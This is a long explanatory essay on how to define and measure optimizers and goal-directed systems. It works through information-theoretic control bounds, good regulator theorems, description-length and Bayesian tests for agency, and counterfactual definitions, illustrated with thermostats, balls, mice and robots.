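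Scheffler's other problem is that the same behavior can fit several goals. A torpedo that approaches a ship also approaches the ship's flag, its captain and the water under its hull. We can rule out the flag by moving it to another boat and seeing that the torpedo doesn't follow it. But if the torpedo steers by sound, the same kind of test shows that it follows a noisy decoy and not a silent ship. Its goal would then be the noise, although its designers wanted it to hit ships. Similarly, a thermostat regulates the temperature of its own sensor, so holding an ice cube against it can turn on the heating in a warm room. Feedback limits the possible goals to what the system detects, which may not be what people had in mind.

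### Ashby's digits

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, doubted that adaptation needed a special explanation. In a 1962 essay, he argued that any isolated system with fixed laws tends toward equilibrium, and that whatever remains at equilibrium will look well adapted because the laws don't destroy it.

He illustrated this with a computer memory full of digits from 0 to 9. The computer repeatedly takes two digits, multiplies them, and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. For example, 3 and 4 make 12, so a 2 replaces the 3. If all ten digits are equally common, the new digit is even in 75 of the 100 possible pairings, so even digits become more common. It is zero in 27 of them, although only a tenth of the original digits were zeros. Once a digit is zero it stays zero, so zeros spread until they fill the memory. Someone who first looked at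 the memory late might conclude that its contents had adapted to survive multiplication.

Ashby's argument resembles the triviality objection, but it is about where systems end up rather than how an object shifts probabilities. If settling into equilibrium is enough for purpose, nearly everything that lasts has a purpose. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, tried to say what else purpose requires.

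### Nagel's independence condition

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), and again in 1977, Nagel described two signs of goal-directed behavior. Plasticity means the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points. Persistence means it keeps to the goal by making changes that compensate for disturbances. These signs are close to Flint's basins and perturbations, and a ball in a bowl shows both. To exclude things like the ball or a pendulum, Nagel therefore added the condition that the variables controlling the outcome must be able to vary independently of one another.

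One of his examples is the share of water in the blood. If it rises, the kidneys remove more water, and if it falls, the muscles release some. A healthy body responds this way, but no general law of nature requires it to. In kidney disease, the blood can be too watery while the kidneys do nothing. The ball's distance from the bottom of the bowl, in contrast, fixes the force pushing it back, so it can't be halfway up the side without gravity pulling it down the slope.

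Suppose the room is either cold or warm and the heating is either on or off. All four combinations are physically possible, but the thermostat produces only two, "cold and on" and "warm and off". The ball can be to the left or right of the bottom, and the slope can push it left or right, but only two of these combinations can occur in the bowl. So the thermostat meets Nagel's condition and the ball doesn't, as he intended.

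However, a room can be cold with the heating off only if the thermostat is disconnected or hasn't reacted yet. With the wiring intact, the temperature determines whether the heating is on, just as the ball's position determines the force on it. If we may cut a wire in the first case, a critic can ask why we may not turn the bowl upside down in the second, so that it pushes the ball away from the center.

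Nagel could answer that cutting the wire leaves the room and the heater as they were, whereas turning the bowl over changes what does the pushing. That seems right for machines with separate sensors and motors. But it relies on dividing a system into parts, which Flint found easy for a robot and hard for a tree. A tree bends toward light because cells on its shaded side grow longer, and it isn't obvious which variables Nagel would count as independent.

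### How much is an observation worth?

Control theorists draw a similar distinction between closed-loop controllers, which act on measurements of the system they control, and open-loop controllers, which don't. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) worked out how much difference the measurements can make. They measured a controller's success by the entropy it removes, or how much more predictable it makes the system's state.

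Let *X* be the state before the action, *A* the action and *Y* the state afterwards. The mutual information between *X* and *A* is the average amount that somebody would learn about the state by seeing only the action:

*I*(*X*;*A*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*A*),

where *H*(*X*|*A*) is the entropy that remains in *X* once the action is known. It is zero if the action doesn't depend on the state. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), an exposition of the result for researchers in agent foundations, describes controllers of that kind as "blind" and the others as "sighted". The theorem is

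*H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*) ≤ Δ + *I*(*X*;*A*),

where Δ is the most entropy that any blind controller with the same available actions could remove, from any starting distribution. Each bit of information about the state can therefore improve on Δ by at most one bit.

A switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. A controller that can set it to 1 removes the whole bit, so Δ is 1. It needs no information about the switch's current state, because the switch ends up at 1 wherever it started. A bottle cap likewise blocks the neck whatever the water is doing.

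Now suppose the controller can only flip the switch or wait. Waiting leaves the two probabilities as they are and flipping swaps them, so a controller that can't observe the switch removes no entropy, and Δ is 0. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help, and it adds entropy if one state is already more likely. For example, if the switch starts at 1 with probability 0.8, flipping it half the time raises the entropy from 0.72 bits to 1. But a controller that observes the switch first can flip it when it is at 0 and wait when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 1. If both states were equally likely at the start, the controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, its action carries only 0.53 bits of information about the switch's initial state, and it removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

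The proof considers one action at a time. When a sighted controller flips the switch, it does what a blind controller that always flips would do, except that it has already sorted the switches. Within each sorted group, it can remove at most Δ of the uncertainty. Its only advantage is the sorting, which reduces the uncertainty about the state by *I*(*X*;*A*) on average. Because the sorted groups can have different distributions from the original, Δ has to cover every possible starting distribution. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the exposition, illustrates this with an environment that penalizes wrong guesses.

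Information is most useful when a system becomes less predictable on its own. In some chaotic systems, a small range of possible states spreads out at every step whatever the controller does. If the range doubles each time, uncertainty about the state grows by one bit per step under a controller that can't observe it. Touchette and Lloyd's result implies that a controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop this growth.

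### The thermostat and the ball again

Suppose a room is equally likely to be one degree too cold or one degree too warm. Over the next few minutes it will gain a degree with the heating on and lose a degree with it off. A heater that is always on leaves the room either at the right temperature or two degrees too warm, so one bit of uncertainty remains. A thermostat gets the temperature right in both cases, so by the theorem its action must carry at least one bit of information about the room.

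The ball needs no such information, because the slope brings it to the bottom without anything measuring where it is. The exposition makes a similar comparison between ear plugs and noise-cancelling headphones. The headphones detect incoming sound and play an inverted copy, so they share information with the sound, unlike the plugs, which muffle it without registering it.

This quantifies the difference between the thermostat and the ball, but it doesn't solve Nagel's problem of dividing up the system, because the theorem applies only after someone has decided where the controller ends and the environment begins. We treated the slope as part of the environment. If we treat the push from the slope as the action, the action carries information about the ball's position, since the push goes left when the ball is on the right. We could also treat the thermostat as part of the room, which would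 then regulate itself without a controller.

The boundary is also harder to draw when a process runs over time. A heater on a timer never measures the room, but after an hour we can infer something about the temperature from its settings, because they helped to cause it. To deal with this in processes that run continuously, Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, count only the information in the latest measurement that the controller's past actions don't already provide.

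### What the bound does not show

The theorem sets a minimum for the information a controller uses, but this can be far below the amount actually used. In a game from the exposition, a computer picks five binary digits at random and a player enters five digits of their own. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. Δ for this game is 1 bit. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem then implies only that the player used at least 1.17 bits, although they used 4. A player can also waste information by seeing all five digits and entering the opposite of each, which puts 5 bits of information in their action but removes no entropy.

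Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome is the good one. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026), from a research fellowship at Dovetail, shows how this can make the bound useless. Suppose it rains half the time, and someone can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. They succeed if they go out with the right equipment. A person who succeeds 99% of the time must know a lot about the weather (about 0.92 bits, if their mistakes are equally likely in rain and sunshine). But someone who always stays at home always fails, which makes the outcome perfectly predictable. Δ is therefore at least 1 bit, so the theorem can't establish that the successful person knew anything about the weather.

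*Goal directed optimisation requires information* replaces entropy with the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes and a chosen goal distribution, and proves a similar bound with a correction term. Staying at home scores badly on this measure, so the bound does imply that the successful person had information about the weather. However, someone has to supply the goal, which we may not know when we meet an unfamiliar object.

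Even when the bound is tight, it concerns information about the current state, not a model of how the state will change. A thermostat's action carries information about the temperature, but nothing in the thermostat represents how quickly rooms lose heat. The exposition suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could detect a model of the environment's dynamics.

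### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Roger Conant and Ashby claimed to have an answer in a 1970 paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that their proof establishes only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treat that fixed response as the model. But the response could be the same for every state, so a controller that always sets the switch to 1 would count as a model of the switch.

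*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result with a different notion of a model. An observer chooses which states are acceptable. The regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable joint states of the regulator and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret an internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it within the set.

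Suppose a room warms by one degree per step with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off, and that 19, 20 and 21 degrees are acceptable. After each step, the thermostat switches on if the room is at 19 or below, and off otherwise. Once the system is in one of three joint states ("on" at 19, "off" at 20 or "off" at 21), it stays within those three. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. When the thermostat is off, this belief implies that the next reading will be 19 or 20. A reading of 19 switches it on, which matches the belief that the room is at 19. A reading of 20 leaves it off, so the belief is again "20 or 21", which is correct but less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow regulators to forget information in this way.

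Virgo and colleagues prove that this interpretation is available for every good regulator, but they accept that the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop holds it, and this belief never changes because the doorstop's state never does. A bottle cap has a model in the same sense. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue. They describe the detective as more "intertwined" with the environment but leave a measure of this for later work, so their theorem can't yet distinguish optimizers from objects like doorstops.

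They also hold that the model belongs partly to the observer, who chooses the system's boundary, its goal and the interpretation. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) defines a model without referring to an observer's interpretation. Under its definition, a regulator contains a model of its world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest program that describes the world, by more than a small allowance. Having a model is then a matter of degree, and it doesn't depend on any choice of probabilities. But the definition seems likely to apply to the bottle cap too, because you can work out the width of the bottle's neck and the spacing of its thread from a full description of the cap.

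### Models in agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming much more than regulation. Their agent can accept any goal from a large class, including long sequences of subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, its laws don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. They show that anyone who can watch how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action leads from one state to another.

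Suppose a robot can press a stiff button that works with probability 0.3. We offer it a choice of two goals: turn left, then press the button ten times with at most *k* successes, or turn right, then press it ten times with more than *k*. The chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so for *k* = 2 a perfect robot turns right. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so for *k* = 3 it turns left. We can infer from where it switches that the button works about three times in ten, even if we knew nothing about the button beforehand and can't see inside the robot.

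With longer goals the estimate improves. If *P* is the true probability and *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence the agent can handle, the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the button and a robot with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it fell at about the expected rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

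The theorem assumed an agent that never acts at random and sees the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that a smaller class of goals is enough. For agents that randomize, δ has to be below one half. A robot that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin, then does its best at the goal it picked, succeeds half the time however the button behaves. That is always at least half the best possible chance, so a δ of one half would allow this robot even though its choice reveals nothing about the button.

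The theorem doesn't imply that a stone has a model, because a stone can't be given goals. But it also doesn't apply to a thermostat, or to a chess program that can only try to win. Richens and colleagues prove separately that even a perfect agent needs no model of this kind if its goals concern only the next state. They also caution that their result shows only that a model is encoded in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without doing any planning. These results are therefore better evidence about what very capable agents must know than about which systems count as optimizers.

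### Learning which world one is in

Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's essay, thinks his definition leaves out learning. In her view, agency is optimization plus learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. If learning isn't required, she argues, bacteria optimize for infection and a runaway greenhouse effect optimizes for heat. People who worry about AI would then have to treat pandemics and climate change as the same kind of risk, although these call for very different solutions.

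If a thermostat is wired backwards, its "on" signal starts the air conditioning and its "off" signal starts the heating. When the room gets cold, the thermostat keeps making it colder indefinitely. Its sensor works perfectly, but measuring the temperature isn't enough to control it. A controller that learns could try each signal, detect which one warms the room, and then keep the room comfortable with either wiring. To do this, it needs one more bit of information than the thermostat uses, which is the way it is wired.

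The range of worlds determines how demanding this requirement is. A thermostat copes with open windows, cold nights and badly insulated walls without having information about them in advance, so in a modest sense it steers many possible worlds. But it doesn't learn, because it responds to a given reading in the same way whatever happened before. No learner can cope with every world. Kosoy sets aside worlds with traps, where a single mistake does permanent damage and the learner has no chance to use what it finds out. Richens and colleagues also exclude traps, by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other.

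A chess program that chooses its moves from the current position and keeps nothing from earlier games would fail Kosoy's test if someone changed the rules without giving it the new ones. Excluding such a program would be a serious fault in a definition of an optimizer, but Kosoy proposes learning as a condition for being an agent, which is a narrower class.

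## When a goal predicts better than a mechanical description

Someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will beat them. They only have to suppose that it is trying to win. Supposing that a stone is trying to do something doesn't improve anyone's predictions. This suggests that for a thing to be an optimizer, the description of its behavior must also be shorter with a goal than without one, even including the statement of the goal.

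The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat a thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever satisfies its desires, given its beliefs. We take the physical stance when we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Dennett used the example of a lectern to show that the intentional stance doesn't always improve our predictions. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

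*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three more of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally long, so neither stance has a clear advantage. The last example is a computer that plays games, for which the paper uses the part of the program AlphaGo that suggests moves. This part plays Go well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. However, that line only helps an observer who knows the rules of Go and has some idea of what a good move looks like.

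### Paying for the goal

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how we could know that a random-looking series of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. He answers with a version of Occam's razor called minimum message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of events by more than the length of that statement. Naming one particular series of 30 flips takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the total description is no shorter. The test therefore excludes goals chosen after the fact to match the outcome, without a separate rule against them.

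For a coin that always lands heads, "the coin wants to land heads" is short and predicts every flip, but "the coin always lands heads" is just as good and doesn't mention wanting. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no better description leaves out the goal. He expects goals to be useful when we can't predict the steps a system will take but can predict a narrow final outcome.

Suppose a robot crosses a building by unpredictable routes and stops at one of 64 points. If we know nothing about the robot, recording where a run ends takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. In fact it always stops at point 37. Saying that the robot is trying to reach point 37 might take 20 bits, of which 6 pick out the point and 14 say that the robot is trying to get there. After that, we don't need to record the endpoints. The total saving after *n* runs is

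6*n* − 20 bits.

This is −2 after three runs and 4 after four, so the goal pays for itself from the fourth run.

If the robot is less reliable, it takes more runs before stating the goal shortens the total record. Suppose it reaches point 37 in 90% of its runs and otherwise stops at one of the other points at random. Recording an endpoint then takes 1.07 bits on average, even when the goal is known. Knowing the goal therefore saves only 4.93 bits a run, and the total saving exceeds the bits needed to state the goal from the fifth run onward.

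The goal also has to give a shorter total description than "every run ends at point 37". That statement might take only 6 bits, and for the reliable robot it saves the same 6 bits a run as the goal does, so its total is always 14 bits shorter. The goal can make up the difference only by predicting something more. Suppose somebody closes a few doors before each run, and anyone who knows where the robot is going can work out which of two entrances it will use at the end. Predicting the entrance saves one more bit a run, so the goal gives the shorter total from the fifteenth run.

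Yudkowsky argues that we use some of our evidence to establish that an optimizer is present, some to infer its target, and some to infer its power. What we have inferred should then predict the remaining evidence well, and he calls this surplus an "epistemic profit". If an observer needs three runs of a robot to make these inferences, there is no surplus until the fourth run, even though the robot hasn't changed. So Yudkowsky's test is a way to judge when we have good reason to ascribe a goal. To use it as a definition of an optimizer, we would have to count possible runs as well as observed ones.

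The encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky revised in May 2026 defines optimization as a viewpoint we take on a process when we can easily predict its outcome by supposing that something has forced the outcome toward a target. The entry illustrates this by comparing Stockfish with a ball on a complicated mountain. The supposition works for Stockfish, but if we predicted that the ball would avoid the pits and take a fast route to the bottom, we would usually be wrong.

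Yudkowsky adds that physical noise affects the ball, so in principle we can know Stockfish in more detail, but Stockfish is still more of an optimizer because the test is which description is useful. In a smooth valley without pits, "it is trying to get as low as possible" correctly predicts where the ball will rest. But "it rolls downhill" is shorter and also works on the mountain, so the mechanical description is better for the ball.

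### Utility as a code

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, relates goals to description lengths in another way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common states and long ones to rare states, much as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If *m* is the distribution the code is designed for, a state *x* takes log₂ (1/*m*(*x*)) bits. Wentworth lets us choose *m* to suit a goal, even if it doesn't match the actual probabilities of the states. If we design the code for a world with a house on a site, the finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one. Builders who turn the lumber into a house therefore shorten the description of the site.

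If the actual probabilities are *p*, the average length is

Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ (1/*m*(*x*)).

For Wentworth, optimizing means changing *p* to reduce this average. This turns out to be equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For any utility function *u* over finitely many states, we can set

*m*(*x*) = 2^(α*u*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* then has log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits, so each extra unit of utility makes it α bits shorter.

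For the heated room, let "warm" have a utility of 1 and "cold" a utility of 0, and let α be 2. Then *m* gives "warm" a probability of 0.8 and "cold" 0.2, so describing "warm" takes 0.32 bits and describing "cold" takes 2.32. Without a heater, the room is warm half the time and the average description takes 1.32 bits. With the heater, the average falls to 0.72 bits, and if the room were always warm, it would be 0.32.

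We can also write the average as

*H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*m*).

To maximize utility, an agent therefore has to make the world both predictable and similar to *m*. The ordinary heater produces the distribution *m*, so its KL divergence is zero, but its entropy is 0.72 bits. A heater that never fails has zero entropy and a KL divergence of 0.32 bits, so its total is lower. Leon Lang, who reviewed the essay, compares this to machine learning in reverse, because Wentworth's agent adjusts the world to match a model, while researchers usually adjust a model to match the world.

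Readers raised two difficulties. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible can always want more, but no description is shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that the problem doesn't arise with finitely many states. With infinitely many, every description may be infinitely long, but we can still say that one is two bits longer than another. Another reader imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and someone who hates a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Picking out one of the states they like takes 99.58 bits instead of 100. Avoiding every state they hate is a great success for this person, but it barely narrows down the state of the world.

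Wentworth's equation does not exclude the stone. If "left" has a utility of 1 and "right" has 0, the stone reduces the average description length from 1.32 bits to 0.72, exactly as the heater does. The equation doesn't count the bits needed to state *m*, so a goal that copies out what happened adds nothing to the total. The equation also measures how long the world's description is in a code chosen to suit the goal, whereas Dennett and Yudkowsky ask whether knowing the goal helps an observer predict what will happen.

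### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare a goal directly with a mechanical description. They call a system a device when they describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Both descriptions can apply to anything, so they calculate which is more probable. If each starts with a probability of one half, Bayes' theorem gives

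P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / (P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)).

P(behavior | device) is the probability of the behavior averaged over many possible devices. P(behavior | agent) is averaged over possible goals, assuming that an agent with a given goal chooses a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. It is also averaged over ε, because the agent's competence isn't known in advance.

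They tested this on a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. The system can move in four directions, and each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. That makes 24 possible situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 10¹⁴, devices that always make the same move in a given situation. We can give the results in bits because the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability is a description length.

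| Behavior | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 bits | 16 bits |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 93 bits | 44 bits |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 bits | 208 bits |

A system that turned whenever it met a wall was also much easier to describe as a device, although someone watching might say it wanted to avoid walls. The system that took 66 steps counts as an agent despite its detours, because the balloon was hard to reach. The system that changed targets counts as an agent only if agents are allowed to switch goals. With a single fixed goal, its description as an agent takes 133 bits, more than its description as a device.

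The method gave the random system a 92% probability of being a device, but neither the device nor the agent description suits it. Describing every move as random would have taken only 200 bits, two for each step. Orseau and colleagues compare only the two averages, so their method has to favor one of them.

The results also depend on how many goals the observer considers. With four balloons, naming the goal takes 2 bits, and the system that went straight to a balloon took about 10 fewer bits to describe as an agent than as a device. With 10,000 equally likely goals, naming the right one would have taken 13.3 bits. The device description would then have been shorter, provided none of the extra goals helped to explain the path.

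Another problem arises if a device can be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable. A device can then contain a planner, a program that takes a goal and works out the best action. Describing an agent as a device only requires adding the planner, whose length is the same for every goal. Conversely, we can describe any deterministic device as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what that device does, as in the proof that every policy is optimal for some reward function. If goals are programs too, this also adds only a fixed length. The lengths of the two descriptions therefore can't differ by more than a fixed number of bits, however long we watch.

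Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. A device that contains a planner is then penalized for the time it spends planning, while an agent is not. But they point out that this may favor agents so much that everything looks like one. They suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal to compensate, but someone still has to choose the size of these penalties, and that choice can determine the answer in a close case.

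In 2016, Caspar Oesterheld used Bayes' theorem to ascribe preferences to physical objects in cellular automata, which are simulated worlds such as the Game of Life. Under Bayes' theorem, a goal is more probable if it was probable to begin with and would probably lead to what the object does. For example, the goal "keep moving diagonally" fits a glider well. But MacDermott and Fox observe that Oesterheld didn't consider specific models of how something with a given goal behaves. We need such a model to calculate how probable the glider's path is under that goal, because a clumsy agent would follow a different path from a perfect one.

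### How rare is a policy this good?

Kosoy compares a goal with the rarity of policies that serve it as well. *PreDCA*, a summary of one of her talks, gives the probability that an agent has the utility function *U* as proportional to

2^(−*K*(*U*)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by *U*).

Here *K*(*U*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *U*. A goal is therefore more probable if it is simple and if few policies would serve it as well as the agent's policy does. Taking the base-two logarithm gives a score for how agent-like the system is, equal to Yudkowsky's number of bits, calculated over policies instead of outcomes, minus *K*(*U*). Kosoy wants an AI system to use calculations like this to work out who its user is and what the user wants.

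Suppose a thermostat can take ten different readings, and its policy sets the heating to on or off for each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies. If only the thermostat's own policy keeps the room comfortable, a random one does as well with probability 1/1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. The thermostat's score is this figure minus the number of bits needed to state its goal, so it scores 2 if the goal takes 8 bits and −2 if it takes 12. This fits Dennett's view of the thermostat as a borderline case.

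The penalty for complexity cancels the gain from an artificial goal. "Do exactly what this thermostat does" also gets 10 bits, but specifying which of the 1,024 policies we mean takes about 10 bits, so the score is about zero. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, but a goal that specifies every detail of the table is so complex that the penalty cancels the gain.

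This only works if the random policies favor simplicity, as the goals do. Suppose a jammed switch can receive ten million different signals and stays off whatever the signal. If every table of responses is equally likely, the chance that a random policy also stays off every time is one in 2^10,000,000. "Always stay off" is a very short goal, so the switch scores almost ten million bits. But if we generate policies by running short random programs, many of them will always stay off, and the switch scores very low.

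### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and Fox measure how much a goal helps to predict a system's actions, compared with assuming that it acts at random. They call this measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For each goal, they imagine agents at every level of competence, and at each level they choose the most random behavior that is consistent with it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. For a single decision, the resulting probability of an action *a* is proportional to

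*e*^(β*u*(*a*)),

where *u*(*a*) is the expected utility of the action. When β is zero the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is how much better the most accurate of these agents predicts the actual behavior than a random agent does.

In MacDermott and Fox's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving toward the cheese, so its average surprisal is 0.72 bits. The average surprisal for a random agent is 1 bit, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 1 bit. MacDermott and Fox use natural logarithms, so their scores for the two mice are 0.19 and 0.69.

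Because the score uses the best value of β, it doesn't depend on the unit of the utility function. Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged. The older method from which the score was adapted does depend on the unit if we simply insert a utility function. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the older method predicts success with probability 0.88, which rises to 0.98 if we double the utilities.

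A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time. It scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict what the mouse does. It still scores 1 bit for the goal of being on the left, as would a stone that sent every leaf left, if we counted each leaf's direction as a decision. The ball in the valley also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting to the bottom. It goes left when it is on the right side and right when it is on the left, so this goal predicts its direction as well as "get the cheese" predicts the direction of a perfect mouse. The score compares the goal's predictions only with random behavior, so the ball doesn't lose points for having an equally short mechanical description.

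MacDermott and Fox also tested their method on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. They scored agents both for the real goal and for whichever goal a small neural network found to fit best. The more often agents acted at random, the closer both scores fell to zero. In another test, they made the task easier by enlarging the target region from one square to several. The score for the real goal fell because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agents always went to the nearest target squares, and the network found a goal that rewarded only those.

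One of their theorems applies to Filan's liver example. If a system affects one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for some goal about the nearer thing as for any goal about the farther one. If the liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, its score for health is at least as high as its score for wealth. But the scores can be equal, because a high bank balance may require keeping the owner alive. To break the tie, we would have to penalize more complex descriptions. "Keep blood sugar steady" directly predicts what the liver does, whereas a prediction based on the bank balance also requires an explanation of how wealth depends on blood sugar.

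The score also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If a goal may refer to a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because the goal can be to take those actions. MacDermott and Fox therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very informative. They exclude this case by measuring goals about other variables, but then an observer who doesn't think of the right variable may give a strongly goal-directed system a low score. They conclude that the score measures how much evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

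### Observers who know the code

The main objection to this approach is that whether a system counts as an optimizer can change with the observer's knowledge, even if the system stays the same. Suppose we have the robot's source code and a plan of the building, and can compute every route before the robot sets off. We then already know where it will end up, so naming its goal adds 20 bits to our description without improving our predictions. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he says that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and might never need to mention what the human wants.

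A commenter on that essay applies the same reasoning to a program that plays provably correct checkers. The commenter argues that playing checkers would then require no optimization, because its solution is now as deterministic as water running downhill. That conclusion is hard to accept, particularly for Filan, who wants to recognize an optimizer from its code and so thinks reading the code should reveal the goal rather than make it redundant.

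A partial answer is to limit the observer's computing power. As with the devices, we can add one bit each time the computing time doubles. Suppose simulating one of the robot's runs takes 2³⁰ steps, while finding the endpoint from its goal takes 2⁴. Someone who already has the code needs no bits to state it, so simulating *n* runs requires 30 + log₂ *n* bits. Using the goal requires 20 + 4 + log₂ *n* bits. If we only need to know where the robot stops, using the goal requires 6 fewer bits, however many runs there are. But if a simulation took fewer than 2²⁴ steps, using the code would require fewer bits, so a faster way to simulate the robot could turn it from an optimizer into a mere device.

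Orseau and colleagues also mention adjusting the prior probabilities to an observer's background knowledge and computing limits, which makes it clear whose judgment we are reporting. For example, we could ask whether a program is an optimizer for a person who sees only its inputs and outputs and has an ordinary computer. Different observers would still get different answers, but each answer would be a fact others could check. Orseau and colleagues present their definition as relative for this reason.

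A goal can also remain useful to someone who knows the code. We can use Stockfish's code to predict its moves, but not those of the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen or next year's chess program. If we assume that each is trying to win, we can predict the usual result for all three. Someone with unlimited computing power and the full details of every player could make predictions without assuming a goal, but they would need a separate simulation for each player, and only the goal would show what the players have in common.

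*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and Fox's definition, and argues that researchers who look for goals in a system's internal states also have trouble defining what should count as a goal. It proposes studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

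That conclusion seems right for tests based on which description is easiest for a particular observer to use. Kosoy's formula is less affected by the problem because it doesn't compare the goal with the observer's best mechanical description. Reading the robot's code doesn't change the length of its goal or the share of random policies that would serve that goal as well as the robot's policy does. An observer who knew everything would calculate the same score as anyone else with the right facts, provided they agreed on a language for stating goals and on how to choose the random policies.

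## Whether behavior would change if its consequences changed

A bottle cap stays on regardless of the consequences. If the bottle contains fermenting cider, the cap still seals the neck, even though the trapped gas can burst the bottle and spill everything. A person who wanted to keep the cider in would loosen the cap to let the gas out. This suggests another condition, that an optimizer acts as it does because of the results, so it would act differently if the results were different. An experimenter could check this by changing the results, without working out which description of the system is shortest.

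In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their counterexample is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water completely, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The same condition could be applied to optimizers.

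### A mouse on ice

The definition uses causal graphs. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it headed for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The graph has three variables (the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese), with arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese.

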